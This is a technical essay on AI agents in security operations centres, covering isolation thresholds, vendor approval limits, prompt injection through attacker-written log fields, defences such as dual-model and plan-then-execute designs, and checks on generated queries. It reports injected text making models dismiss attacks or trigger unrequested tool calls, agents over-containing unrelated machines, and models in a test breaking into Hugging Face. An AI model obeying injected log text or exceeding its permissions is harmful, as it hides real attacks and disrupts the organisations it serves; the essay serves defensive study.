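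These thresholds let the system treat the machines in the running request differently. Suppose the evidence indicates a 60% chance that LAPTOP-2 is compromised, the same chance for MAIL-1, and a 1% chance for the security team's scanner. The system should then isolate LAPTOP-2 at once, ask a person about MAIL-1, and leave the scanner alone until someone has looked at it.

This rule is consistent with the earlier one, which required 99.2% certainty before a system isolated machines without asking, because the two rules concern different probabilities. In the earlier rule, p was the chance that the system had understood the request, and the analyst was at the keyboard and could answer in a minute. Here p is the chance that the machine is compromised, and approval may take much longer.

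The length of the wait affects the threshold through D. Suppose that an attack that spreads costs 90 hours of work. If there is a 10% chance that it spreads while the system waits for approval, D is 0.1 × 90 = 9 hours, the figure used above. A quicker or slower approval changes both thresholds:

| Chance that the attack spreads during the wait | D | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the server |
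|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 45 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

A SOC staffed around the clock can therefore require more evidence before an automatic isolation than one staffed only during the day. The same system could also use stricter limits during the day than at night.

Using the same D for a laptop and a server simplifies the comparison but is unrealistic, because an attacker who controls a central server can usually do far more damage. If that makes D ten times as large, 90 hours instead of 9, the threshold for the server falls from 0.85 to 0.36. A rule that important servers always need approval may therefore guard against the lesser harm when the attack is real. Hardly any organisation knows H and D precisely, but the formula at least shows which estimates matter.

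The formula also treats a wrong isolation as a simple false alarm, as if no other machine were compromised. A mistranslated request can have a worse result, because the compromised machine exists and stays online while the analyst believes that the attack is over. In the example, the attack has a 10% chance of spreading during the wait, which accounts for 9 of the 90 hours. If nobody looks for the right machine afterwards and the attack is certain to spread eventually, the other 81 hours become part of the harm of acting on the wrong one. For a laptop, H rises from 1 to 82, and the threshold becomes

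```
82 / (82 + 9) = 0.90
```

Here p is the chance that the system found the right machine. A five-step chain that is right 77% of the time does not meet this threshold, even for an ordinary laptop. Most of the extra harm comes from ending the investigation too early. If the tool keeps the alert open after an automatic isolation until someone confirms that the suspicious activity has stopped, the threshold falls back towards 0.10.

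### Models that contain too much

An automatic system also has to estimate p, and language models tend to act too readily. *OpenSec*, a January 2026 test of incident-response agents, gave four leading models the tools to contain an attack. It reports that all four correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but that they also contained things that had nothing to do with the attack.

The test measures this with a "blast radius", the number of wrong containment actions divided by the number of correct ones. If only LAPTOP-2 is compromised and an agent isolates it together with LAPTOP-3, LAPTOP-5 and MAIL-1, the agent has found the attack, but its blast radius is 3. A benchmark that scored only whether the agent isolated the compromised machine would give it full marks.

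*OpenSec* also records how often an agent looked up trustworthy evidence about a target before containing it, which matters because some of the evidence in the test was hostile text meant to mislead the agent. The models tested date from early 2026 at the latest, so newer ones may show more restraint. The measure is still useful to any SOC testing a product, because checking each target before acting can prevent mistakes that a better guess about the attack would not.

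In the simulation of automatic response, the system took 16 actions a day, two of which targeted harmless activity that resembled an attack. One of these isolated an engineer who was working on an incident. When the required confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the system took 14 actions a day, and an average of 1.3 of them, or about 9%, were wrong. If the model were right as often as its stated confidence implied, it would be wrong at most 5% of the time. Two days produce too few actions to measure the error rate precisely, but the result is a reason to check a model's confidence against its record before comparing it with a threshold.

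The average also doesn't show which machines the mistakes affected. If 91% of actions are right, isolating laptops is easily justified at a threshold of 0.10. Isolating a central server is justified only if the model is just as reliable about servers, which may look suspicious more often because so many machines connect to them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would affect little.

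### Where vendors draw the line in 2026

Proofpoint, which sells email and data protection, sets the strictest limit. Its SOC Analyst Agent takes questions in ordinary language, investigates them and recommends a next step, but a person must review and start any remediation, including account changes and containment. In its announcement, Proofpoint says it gives the model room to reason about attacks but "no room to act". The company introduced the agent as a private preview and planned a general release for the end of September 2026. A mistranslated request can still lead the agent to a wrong recommendation, and under the formula above, customers accept the damage D whenever a person is slow to respond.

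In Palo Alto Networks' email tool, customers can approve the agent's plan or let the agent carry it out, but the company always requires approval for sensitive actions. Like Microsoft's approval rule for Perception, this limit fits the H part of the formula because it depends on how much harm an action could do.

SentinelOne lets customers decide where its Purple AI may act on its own and where it must stop for a person's approval. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports the company's announcement that its agents can now investigate alerts, reach verdicts and execute responses. SentinelOne says that Purple AI carries out more than 8,500 investigations of critical alerts a day and that more than a third of eligible customers use it. These figures do not cover automatic responses, so they do not show how many customers let Purple AI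 isolate a machine without approval or how often it isolates the wrong one.

The limits in such a system are only as reliable as the customer's settings. An organisation that allows automatic isolation for "workstations" needs an accurate list of them. If an engineer runs a shared database on a desktop computer that is listed as an ordinary workstation, the system will isolate it without asking for approval.

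Blackpoint Cyber (2026) goes further with an agent for compromised accounts, released in July, that automatically contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts when it has high confidence. People in Blackpoint's own SOC oversee it. The company claims that containment takes less than two minutes on average and as little as 21 seconds. The fastest attack CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, so the agent would stop an attack that fast only if it came close to its own fastest time.

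Accounts are a reasonable place to start automatic containment because disabling one usually affects one person, who can get access back quickly. But an account may belong to a program that many people depend on, or to the administrator who would have to reverse the mistake. Blackpoint says it validated the agent before release and continues to do so, but its announcement gives no rate of wrongly contained accounts. Without that rate, a customer cannot tell whether the agent's "high confidence" is high enough to justify disabling the account of an ordinary employee or the head of IT.

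Intezer launched Workflows for selected customers in August. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Intezer adds automated response workflows to AI SOC* that a user can describe a workflow in plain language, then review, test and activate it. The workflow can then automatically isolate hosts or close alerts as soon as Intezer's system reaches a verdict. The user approves the procedure in advance instead of each action, so a mistranslation is as persistent as one in a Sentinel playbook.

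Closing an alert is one of the hardest actions on this list to undo, even though it takes nothing offline, because nobody has a reason to look at a closed alert again. In its own report, Intezer found that nearly 1% of real incidents began with alerts in the lowest severity class. It estimates that this amounts to about 54 real threats a year for a company with 450,000 alerts. Intezer uses this figure to argue that software should investigate every alert, and says that its own system passes fewer than 2% to people. If that system wrongly closes an alert about one of the 54 threats, no employee will call the help desk about the mistake.

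## Text written by attackers in the data the model reads

An attacker may be able to make a system close an alert about a real attack by writing text that the model will read. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in its data as an instruction. This can happen even when the analyst's request is clear and the query matches it, so a clarifying question would not help. Error rates from ordinary tests are also a poor guide, because a model that misjudges one alert in 20 does so more or less by chance, while an attacker can look for wording that makes it misjudge their alert.

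Security tools are unusually exposed because attackers write part of the telemetry. A web server records the page a visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser reports for itself. An email system records subject lines and attachment names. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers should record such text faithfully because it is evidence, but that doing so passes the attacker's words to every program that reads the log. In most settings, an attacker has to get text into a document that someone will later open. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) observes that a security system logs the attacker's traffic anyway, so the text arrives without extra effort by the attacker.

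For the running request, "Isolate the machines that connected to 203.0.113.7 last week", the risk of the model reading an attacker's text mostly begins after the search. NL2KQL writes its query from the request, the schema and worked examples, which an outsider normally cannot change. If the query returns only the device identifiers that Defender assigned, the results contain no text from the attacker either. But if the model also reads file and program names to judge which machines are compromised, whoever controls those machines may have chosen the names.

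### One text for the request and the data

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, where text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model receives the request and the data as one text and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model more likely to follow the request than instructions in the data, and labels can mark where the data starts, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore those instructions.

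David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He also thinks a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

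### Wrong conclusion, no conclusion, unrequested action

Injected text can have three consequences, which Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, sets out for the agents that SOCs use:

- **A wrong conclusion.** The model reports that an attack is harmless, or sends analysts to investigate a machine that has nothing to do with it.
- **No conclusion.** The text overloads the model or sets off a safety filter, and nobody gets an analysis of the alert.
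- **An action nobody asked for.** The model writes a tool call that serves the attacker, such as one that isolates the mail server.

The first two can happen in any interface where a model reads telemetry. The third can happen only if the interface has permission to act, and an assistant that only writes KQL does not have that permission.

An attacker may also need fewer successes to trigger an action than to hide an attack. Suppose an intrusion leaves ten records, the model judges each one separately, and the injected text has a 68% chance of making it dismiss any given record. If the chances are independent, the model dismisses all ten only 2% of the time (0.68¹⁰). An unrequested action needs only one success, so if each of ten texts has a 5% chance of triggering a tool call, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Hiding an attack is easier when the model summarises all ten records at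 once, because a single misleading text can affect the whole summary.

### What tests and real attacks showed in 2026

The 68% comes from Pandey and Bhujang's laboratory study. They generated synthetic logs, added four kinds of injected text to the malicious ones, and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response, and it had no tools. Each combination of text, task and defence included 120 malicious logs. The table shows the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best:

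| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labels that mark log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

On average across the four kinds of text and three tasks, the injected text succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with the fixed set of answers. But an attacker can choose the kind that works, so the table shows the risk better than the average does. Some of the texts never changed a classification, which suggests that the model would have recognised nearly all of these attacks without injected text in the logs.

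Summaries were the most vulnerable. With the most effective attacker text and no defence, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that it needed no response. None gave an explicit verdict of "benign", so software that looked only for that word would have missed all of these failures.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that in classification without a defence, the crudest kind of injected text would get 92% of the malicious logs labelled benign, but GPT-4o mini mislabelled none of them. Newer models may differ from GPT-4o mini just as much, so the percentages are not estimates for current products.

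Seymour worked with a real company's systems, including its production SIEM. He examined which fields an attacker can write, which of them survive the SIEM's processing, and whether the text then influences the agents that read it. His abstract gives no success rates, so it shows that the problem is worth testing outside the laboratory but not how serious it is there.

There is also evidence that agents act on misleading telemetry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research in which it led agents that run IT systems to compromise those systems. These were not SOC agents, but they too read telemetry and had permission to act on it.

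Criminals have also tried prompt injection on security tools. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), Google's security company Mandiant responded to incidents in March involving a group that used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. This confirms that the threat exists outside research, but it does not show that the scanners followed the injected instructions or that anyone has taken over a SOC's response agent this way.

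### Treating log text as untrusted

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, advises organisations in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) to add safeguards wherever they feed logs to AI systems. The simplest safeguards are labels around the untrusted text and filters that remove suspicious parts of it. Both make an attack harder, as the table shows, but neither can be relied on to stop one.

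Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can always rephrase. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, tested two layers of defence in a simulated SOC against 20 injected texts. Fixed rules caught three, and a language model that checks the alert for hidden instructions caught 18. One of the two the model missed was an attempt to misuse a tool. With so few tests, the model's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and the texts did not come from an attacker who had studied the defence. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored column, reports that human attackers got past all 12 proposed defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

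A filter can also cause the second consequence, no conclusion, because the model never analyses an alert that the filter blocks for suspicious text. That may suit the attacker. Gazani and colleagues therefore record every blocked text and raise a high-severity alert for a person. This is a sensible default, since legitimate software is unlikely to produce text containing instructions for a SOC's language model.

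*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in the research on IT agents, a filter that used the structure of the telemetry blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. But no filter helps when the records are false, since a compromised device can send misleading logs that contain no instructions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes comparing logs with other measurements of the same system, but acknowledges that the sources may agree and still be wrong.

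### Limiting what the interface may do

Since some injected text will get through, the damage depends on what the model is allowed to do next. David C recommends assuming the worst case, which is that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For a SOC interface, this means:

| Permission | Worst result of injected text |
|---|---|
| Search telemetry | A false report |
| Search telemetry and send messages outside the company | Confidential records reach the attacker |
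| Isolate up to five ordinary laptops an hour | Five employees lose their network connection each hour |
| Isolate any device | The company loses its email and other central services |
| Close alerts or delete logs | The attack disappears from view |

Judging permissions this way does not require estimating how often injections succeed. It also shows that a permission can be dangerous even if using it takes nothing offline. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, makes the related recommendation that agents have no write access to logs. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to files. Someone asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it to.

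The agencies also recommend checking permissions at every call instead of once at startup, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them. For the running request, the interface could receive permission to isolate the three laptops the analyst selected, for the next ten minutes, so that text in a log could affect only those laptops.

How far to restrict an agent is harder to settle. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Attackers have no legitimate privileges in a company's network, so under this rule a model that has read their text could not isolate any machines. The "Agents Rule of Two", as SC Media describes it, is less strict and allows an agent at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems, and changing something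 outside itself. An agent that investigates telemetry and then isolates machines has all three.

The agencies' joint guidance recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out isolating a server. But the Australian guidance on cyber defence allows autonomous actions if they are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, which could include isolating an ordinary laptop. In July 2026, after models in an OpenAI test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to give agents minimal permissions and require approval for high-impact actions.

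Limiting an agent's permissions cannot prevent misuse of the permissions it needs. Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal assistant to copy confidential code to an account the testers controlled. The assistant had permission to copy the code, and the site that hosted the account was on its approved list. The testers addressed the assistant directly instead of hiding text in telemetry, but hidden text could exploit the same weakness. For example, a rule that allows an agent to isolate laptops does not specify which laptops it should isolate.

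### Separating the reader from the actor

Another defence is to divide the work so that the model that reads hostile text cannot call tools. The joint guidance recommends clearly separated roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "dual LLM" version, in which a quarantined model reads the untrusted data and stores its answer under a label. The main model decides what to do with the labelled answer without reading its text.

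Suppose the quarantined model reads the records of LAPTOP-2 and answers the question "Is this machine compromised?" Text in a file name cannot make the model isolate MAIL-1, because the model has no tools. But the text can change its answer from yes to no, and the system will then leave LAPTOP-2 online. Restricting the answer to a few options helps only partly. One defence in Pandey and Bhujang's study limited the model to fixed labels, but the most effective injected text still made it label a third of the malicious logs "benign".

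If the quarantined model writes a free-text summary for the incident ticket, the summary may contain instructions from the attacker, and another agent may read them later. The separation has to apply to that agent too.

Some designs put additional software between the two roles. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) screens telemetry before the model reads it and has a separate validator check the model's proposed action. *PocketAgents* (2026) rejects any target that does not appear in the telemetry the agent received. This prevents an agent from acting on an invented machine, but the wrong machine may well appear in the same telemetry and pass this check.

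### Fixing the actions before reading the data

A system can also decide on its actions while it has seen only the analyst's request. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this "plan-then-execute": the model writes the entire plan before any outside data reaches it, and nothing in the data can change the plan afterwards. For the running request, the plan could be:

```
1. Find devices that connected to 203.0.113.7 from 18 to 25 November.
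2. Keep only those on the list of ordinary laptops.
3. Isolate each remaining device.
```

Ordinary software can carry out all three steps, so no model needs to read a log. An attacker could still affect the result by making harmless laptops contact the address, which is a reason to also limit how many laptops can be isolated.

Many requests need more judgement, such as one to isolate only the machines that "look compromised". A model then has to read the machines' records, and the plan has to depend on its answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, concludes that with a fixed plan and a quarantined reader, injected text can make an answer wrong but cannot add a tool call. But if the plan isolates a machine when the answer is yes and closes the alert when it is no, an attacker who changes the answer can get a healthy machine isolated,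 or the alert on a compromised one closed, using only actions already in the plan. A safer plan would leave the alert open after a no.

Fixed plans also make investigation harder, because an analyst often learns what to look for next from the last result. For example, if the firewall's records show only an internal address, the system has to look up which computer held it, and a plan without this step will stop there. A SOC could let the agent choose its searches freely and fix in advance only the actions it may take and their permitted targets. The agent could then follow a new lead but could not isolate a machine outside the permitted set without a new request from the analyst. An attacker's text could still distort the agent's conclusions, and a person approving the new request might rely on them.

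Few organisations can get these protections ready-made. SC Media reports that no mainstream framework for building agents had adopted the dual-model design or CaMeL, a stricter version in which software outside the model decides whether each proposed action may run. Without a new framework, a SOC can still narrow the permissions of the account its assistant already uses.

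## Checking a query or command before it runs

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a wrong tool call, but a system that is allowed to isolate laptops can still isolate the wrong one. Preventing that requires verifying the query or command without relying on the model's own assessment that it is right.

A model's confidence in its own query can be a poor guide to whether the query is correct. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o mini write SQL for 800 questions, review each query, revise it if necessary and state its confidence. The model was at least 90% confident in 99% of the revised queries, but only 47% of them returned the right result. The review had raised that share by less than two percentage points. Newer models may judge their own queries more accurately, but a SOC needs an independent check to find out.

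### Rules that software can enforce

The checks that take the least work are rules that ordinary software applies to the text of a query. A parser and a schema check cover the first two of the four senses of correctness. A validator can add other rules, such as requiring a time limit and capping how much data a query may read.

*AI-Driven Cyber Threat Hunting Assistant*, by Gavharov, Creutzburg and colleagues, describes a 2025 system that combines such rules for Elasticsearch, the search engine that Elastic's products are built on. Software first checks that the model's output is structured as a query. A validator then checks field names and data types, requires a time window and rejects queries that would use too many computing resources. If a query fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. The system can also decline to answer.

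In tests on 12 investigation scenarios, 78% of the queries passed the validator on the first attempt and 95% after two retries, while the system declined 3%. Its average F1 score was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a model that received the schema and worked examples, and 0.58 for a model that received neither. When the researchers changed the schema, the score fell by only 0.03. The pass rates measure only validity, while the F1 score comes closer to measuring whether a query matches an expert's. But if each scenario counts equally, failing one of the 12 completely would lower the average F1 score by 0.08, more than the 0.07 gap between the two best methods.

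Retries can also hide an error instead of fixing it. One retry was enough to recover from 88% of unknown-field errors, but the new query may still use the wrong field. If a validator rejects DestinationIP and the model tries LocalIP instead, the query passes validation but finds nothing, as it would after a bad substitution by NL2KQL's repair step.

Requiring a time range stops a query from searching years of records when the model omits the period. It can also catch some wrong periods. For example, a validator that requires a start time would reject the faulty condition `Timestamp < ago(7d)`, which has only an end time. But it would accept the past seven days when the analyst meant the calendar week. A resource limit should reject a query that exceeds it instead of cutting the results short, because a list that stops after 100 rows may leave out the compromised machine.

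Most errors get past parser and schema checks. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined 667 mistakes that one SQL-writing model made on the BIRD benchmark, and these checks could have caught only nine. The other 658 queries were valid but did not correctly answer the question. In an example from *SQLens* (2025), a valid query returned 0 when the correct answer was 26. In Richardson's test, whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than chance.

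### RulePilot's intermediate form

A model can also write its plan in a simpler form before it writes the query. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RulePilot*, use such an intermediate representation to generate detection rules for Splunk, a widely used SIEM. A detection rule is a stored search that raises an alert when it finds a match. RulePilot breaks the request into steps and records each one as a keyword for the operation, its parameters and a note of its purpose. For the running request, the steps could look like this:

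```
FILTER    | remote address = 203.0.113.7, start = 18 Nov 10:00
          | "machines that connected to the attackers' server"
AGGREGATE | by = device
          | "list each machine once"
```

Software can check that the start time and the address are present before any query exists. RulePilot then writes the rule and looks for faults in its logic, syntax and efficiency. Splunk verifies the syntax in a mode that does not run the search, but the model's opinion of its own logic does not count as verification. RulePilot also runs the rule on real logs and revises it if the results do not fit the request.

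When Wang and colleagues removed the intermediate form, the scores for syntax and readability fell most. When they removed the step-by-step reasoning and self-correction, the main effects were worse logic and missing conditions. A language model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a test on logs.

An example in the paper shows what can get through. The rule is meant to detect someone creating a login profile in Amazon's cloud and signing in soon afterwards. RulePilot's version groups the events so that each row has one event name, and then applies this condition:

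```
where eventName="CreateLoginProfile" AND eventName="ConsoleLogin"
```

No row can have both names, so RulePilot's rule as printed never finds anything, even though its syntax is valid and its fields exist. The researchers' experts compared it with a rule written by GPT-4o alone and criticised GPT-4o's rule for not linking the two events. Running RulePilot's rule on one sign-in of the kind it was meant to detect would have revealed the mistake.

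### Proven queries and the problem with similarity scores

A model is less likely to make such mistakes if it can adapt a query that already works. Saju and Azim (2026) built a framework on this idea in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* and tested it on IBM QRadar and Google SecOps, two SIEMs with different query languages. The framework stores working queries with descriptions of their purpose. When an analyst makes a request, the framework finds the queries whose descriptions are most similar to it and gives them to the model, along with excerpts from the official documentation and a list of permitted keywords, functions and fields.

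With this help, 88% of the generated queries ran without changes, while nearly all the queries from models working alone needed changes. The model receives the list of permitted words as part of the prompt and can still ignore it, although the paper calls the list a hard constraint. A stored query has also been shown to work only for its original purpose. If the closest match finds machines that received connections *from* an address, the model may copy that direction when the user asks about connections *to* an address.

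Saju and Azim also compared the wording of the generated queries with experts' queries. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words the two share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The framework scored 0.384 on BLEU and 0.731 on ROUGE-L, while the best model alone scored 0.149 and 0.522. RulePilot with GPT-4o also scored higher on ROUGE-L than GPT-4o alone, with 0.559 compared to 0.336.

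These scores do not establish that a query is faithful, or even that it returns the same records as the expert's. The correct query for 203.0.113.7 has 15 parts if one splits it at the spaces. The mistaken query with LocalIP differs in one part, so its ROUGE-L score is 14/15 = 0.93. Now consider a query that finds exactly the right machines in different words:

```
DeviceNetworkEvents
| where RemoteIP == "203.0.113.7" and Timestamp > ago(7d)
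| summarize by DeviceId, DeviceName
```

It also has 15 parts, but the longest series it shares with the first query has nine, so it scores 9/15 = 0.60. The useless query scores far higher than the correct one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores can be misleadingly high for rules that look right but do the wrong thing.

Saju and Azim offer indirect evidence that the queries were useful. They asked models to choose the reason for closing an incident, with and without the evidence the queries had found. The best result rose from 78.3% without the evidence to 90.0% with it, but the 90.0% came from combining two models. Individually, one of them improved from 73.2% to 84.8%, and the other stayed at 78.3%.

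### Running the query on a known event

A more direct check is to run the query on data that contain an event it should find. Wang and colleagues did this with 61 simulated attacks, which produced about 230,000 log entries. They ran the generated rules and measured precision and recall for each stage of an attack. These are four of the 13 stages:

| Purpose of the attack stage | RulePilot's precision | RulePilot's recall | GPT-4o's recall alone |
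|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Steal passwords | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Gain higher permissions | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Disrupt or destroy systems | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

RulePilot's rules for detecting password theft returned only attack records, but missed more than half of the records they should have found. A similarity score could not have shown this. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to descriptions that left out the behaviour that reveals the attack. RulePilot may also have had an advantage that a SOC would lack, because it could revise its rules using logs from the system that held the simulated attacks.

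In the running example, the security team can test queries against a known event. Its scanner, SCAN-1, connected to 203.0.113.7 on Friday 20 November, so a query for outgoing connections should return SCAN-1 unless it deliberately excludes the scanner. The LocalIP query returns nothing and the query with `Timestamp < ago(7d)` returns only LAPTOP-1, so both fail the test.

However, a query with `!=` in place of `==` would pass, because SCAN-1 has surely connected to other addresses. The test therefore also needs a machine that has been online all week without contacting the attackers' server, and the query should not return it.

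If no known event exists, the team can create one by connecting from a test laptop to a harmless address the team controls, then run the same query with that address. This also tests whether the laptop's sensor works and its records arrive. A query that passes can still differ from the request in ways the test does not cover. For example, SCAN-1's connection falls within both the past seven days and the previous calendar week, so finding it does not show which period the query used.

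### Putting the query back into words

In back-translation, software or a model turns the finished query into ordinary language so the analyst can compare it with the request. Because the analyst knows what the request meant, they can judge whether the query matches it, including whether it covers the right time period.

A model that describes the query may repeat the original misunderstanding, especially if it has seen the request. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using a program to write the description. For each SQL query in their tests, it describes the sources, joins, filters, calculations, missing values and limits, and the same query always produces the same text. A similar program for KQL would have to describe LocalIP as the device's own address, whatever the analyst had typed.

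Such a description is only useful if the analyst reads it closely, and a complete one can be longer than the query. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who know SQL, could not establish whether users notice when a query is wrong but produces no error, and lists that question first for future work.

### Asking a second model

To avoid depending on the analyst to notice mistakes, a system can have two models separately write a query for the same request, then compare the results. If the queries return different machines, at least one is wrong or the request has more than one reading. Matching results are harder to interpret, because both models may have made the same mistake.

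*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement on wrong answers to legal questions. In that study, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

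Database requests can also be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues asked four models for the "average rental price per day" of films, which could mean the average of each film's daily price or the average price divided by the average rental period. All four models used the first reading, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the second.

The effect of shared errors is easy to underestimate. Suppose that each of two models gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both fail on 40 requests. If they tend to find the same requests difficult, both might fail on 120:

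| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 24 | 72 |
| Different answers | 336 | 208 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 3.6% | 9.1% |

When the models' errors overlap, they disagree less often and look more reliable, although more wrong answers get through. Comparing them still reduces the error rate from 20% to 9.1%. The 60% figure comes from questions with three wrong options. There are many more ways to write a wrong query, so two models may write the same one less often, except where a request has an obvious but wrong reading.

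A second model can also check the first one's query instead of writing its own. Liu and colleagues gave six models 1,019 correct queries and 999 wrong ones. GPT-4o flagged 85% of the wrong queries but also 31% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 20 of a SOC's 100 queries were wrong, it would catch 17, miss three and raise about 25 false alarms. It identified the type of error in only 33% of the queries with a wrong column and 10% of those that misused a date or time function. These two kinds of mistake matter most in the running example.

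Richardson's results are more encouraging. He measured how often a check ranks a correct query above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. Agreement among eight queries written by the same model scored 67.5%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 77% as judges, and combining them raised the score to 82% because their errors differed. The objection about shared mistakes is therefore only partly right, and a judge from a different provider does add information.

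But when Richardson let the system answer only if the two judges' combined score was high enough, it answered 27% of the questions and still got 24% of those wrong. The queries came from a weak model that was wrong more than half the time, so a current system should do better. For now, a second model is useful for choosing which searches to check more closely, but its approval is not enough to justify isolating a machine.

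### Records on which two readings differ

When two queries return different results, the records that cause the difference can help the analyst choose between them. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested this with people who could not program. A language model wrote several SQL queries for each request, and software searched for a database of at most 30 records on which the queries gave different answers. The participants saw the request, the database and the possible answers, and chose the answer they thought was right.

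One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query returned every first name that appeared among both cat owners and dog owners, even if it belonged to different students. In a tiny database, Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, but no Alice has both. Anyone who sees "Alice" among the answers can therefore tell that the query is wrong without reading SQL.

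Eleven participants worked through 240 requests in this way. The queries they selected were right 75% of the time, as often as those that database experts had originally written. The model's first choice was right 59% of the time. The method works only if the correct query is among the candidates.

Comparing two queries by their results requires records on which they would differ, because different queries can agree on all the data at hand. *SpotIt* (2025) searches for a database on which two queries return different results, using formal verification, which reasons about what queries would return on any data. In one of its examples, two queries about hospital patients both returned 2 on the test data but were not equivalent.

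In the running example, the interface could ask whether a laptop that connected only on Monday 16 November belongs on the list. A yes rules out reading "last week" as the past seven days, and a question about the connection on Sunday evening then settles the time zone. Three more questions, about the failed attempt, the incoming connection and the scanner, settle the rest, so five yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among the 24 readings. These are clarifying questions about particular machines instead of the meaning of "last week". The method is more useful when a query returns hundreds of machines, because with only seven the analyst could pick the right ones from the list.

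### Previews, dry runs and undo

Even a faithful query can lead to the wrong action, so the tool calls need checks of their own. The most basic is a preview that lists the exact targets and their number:

```
Isolate 4 of 1,240 devices

LAPTOP-2   laptop    connected Fri 20 Nov 14:40
LAPTOP-3   laptop    connected Tue 24 Nov 11:05
LAPTOP-5   laptop    connected Sun 22 Nov 21:00
SCAN-1     scanner   connected Fri 20 Nov 10:15
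```

Software should build this preview list from the tool calls, since a model's summary of them could be wrong. The system should then act on exactly the devices listed, without repeating the search. If the approval came at 3 p.m. on Friday 27 November and the system ran the query again, LAPTOP-2's connection would no longer fall within the past seven days, so the laptop would stay online. The system would also take offline a machine that had connected on Thursday, although nobody had seen it on the list.

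Software can check the number of targets without a person reading the query. A query with `!=` in place of `==` would return nearly all 1,240 devices, and a limit of 20 isolations per request would block the request to isolate them.

A dry run goes further than a preview. The security tool receives the command, checks permissions and looks up the targets, but changes nothing. PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, offers this through the "WhatIf" option on many of its commands. A dry run could reveal that an identifier belongs to a laptop's old entry from before it was reinstalled, or that a device is switched off. It does not show how the command would affect other people, because the mail server would be listed like any other device that can be isolated.

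Detection rules can be tested in a similar way. According to Elastic's *From plain English to production rule*, analysts can describe a threat in ordinary language, receive a rule, and preview what it would match in live data before it raises any alerts. However, if the attack has never happened at that company, the preview may show no matches whether the rule is correct or useless.

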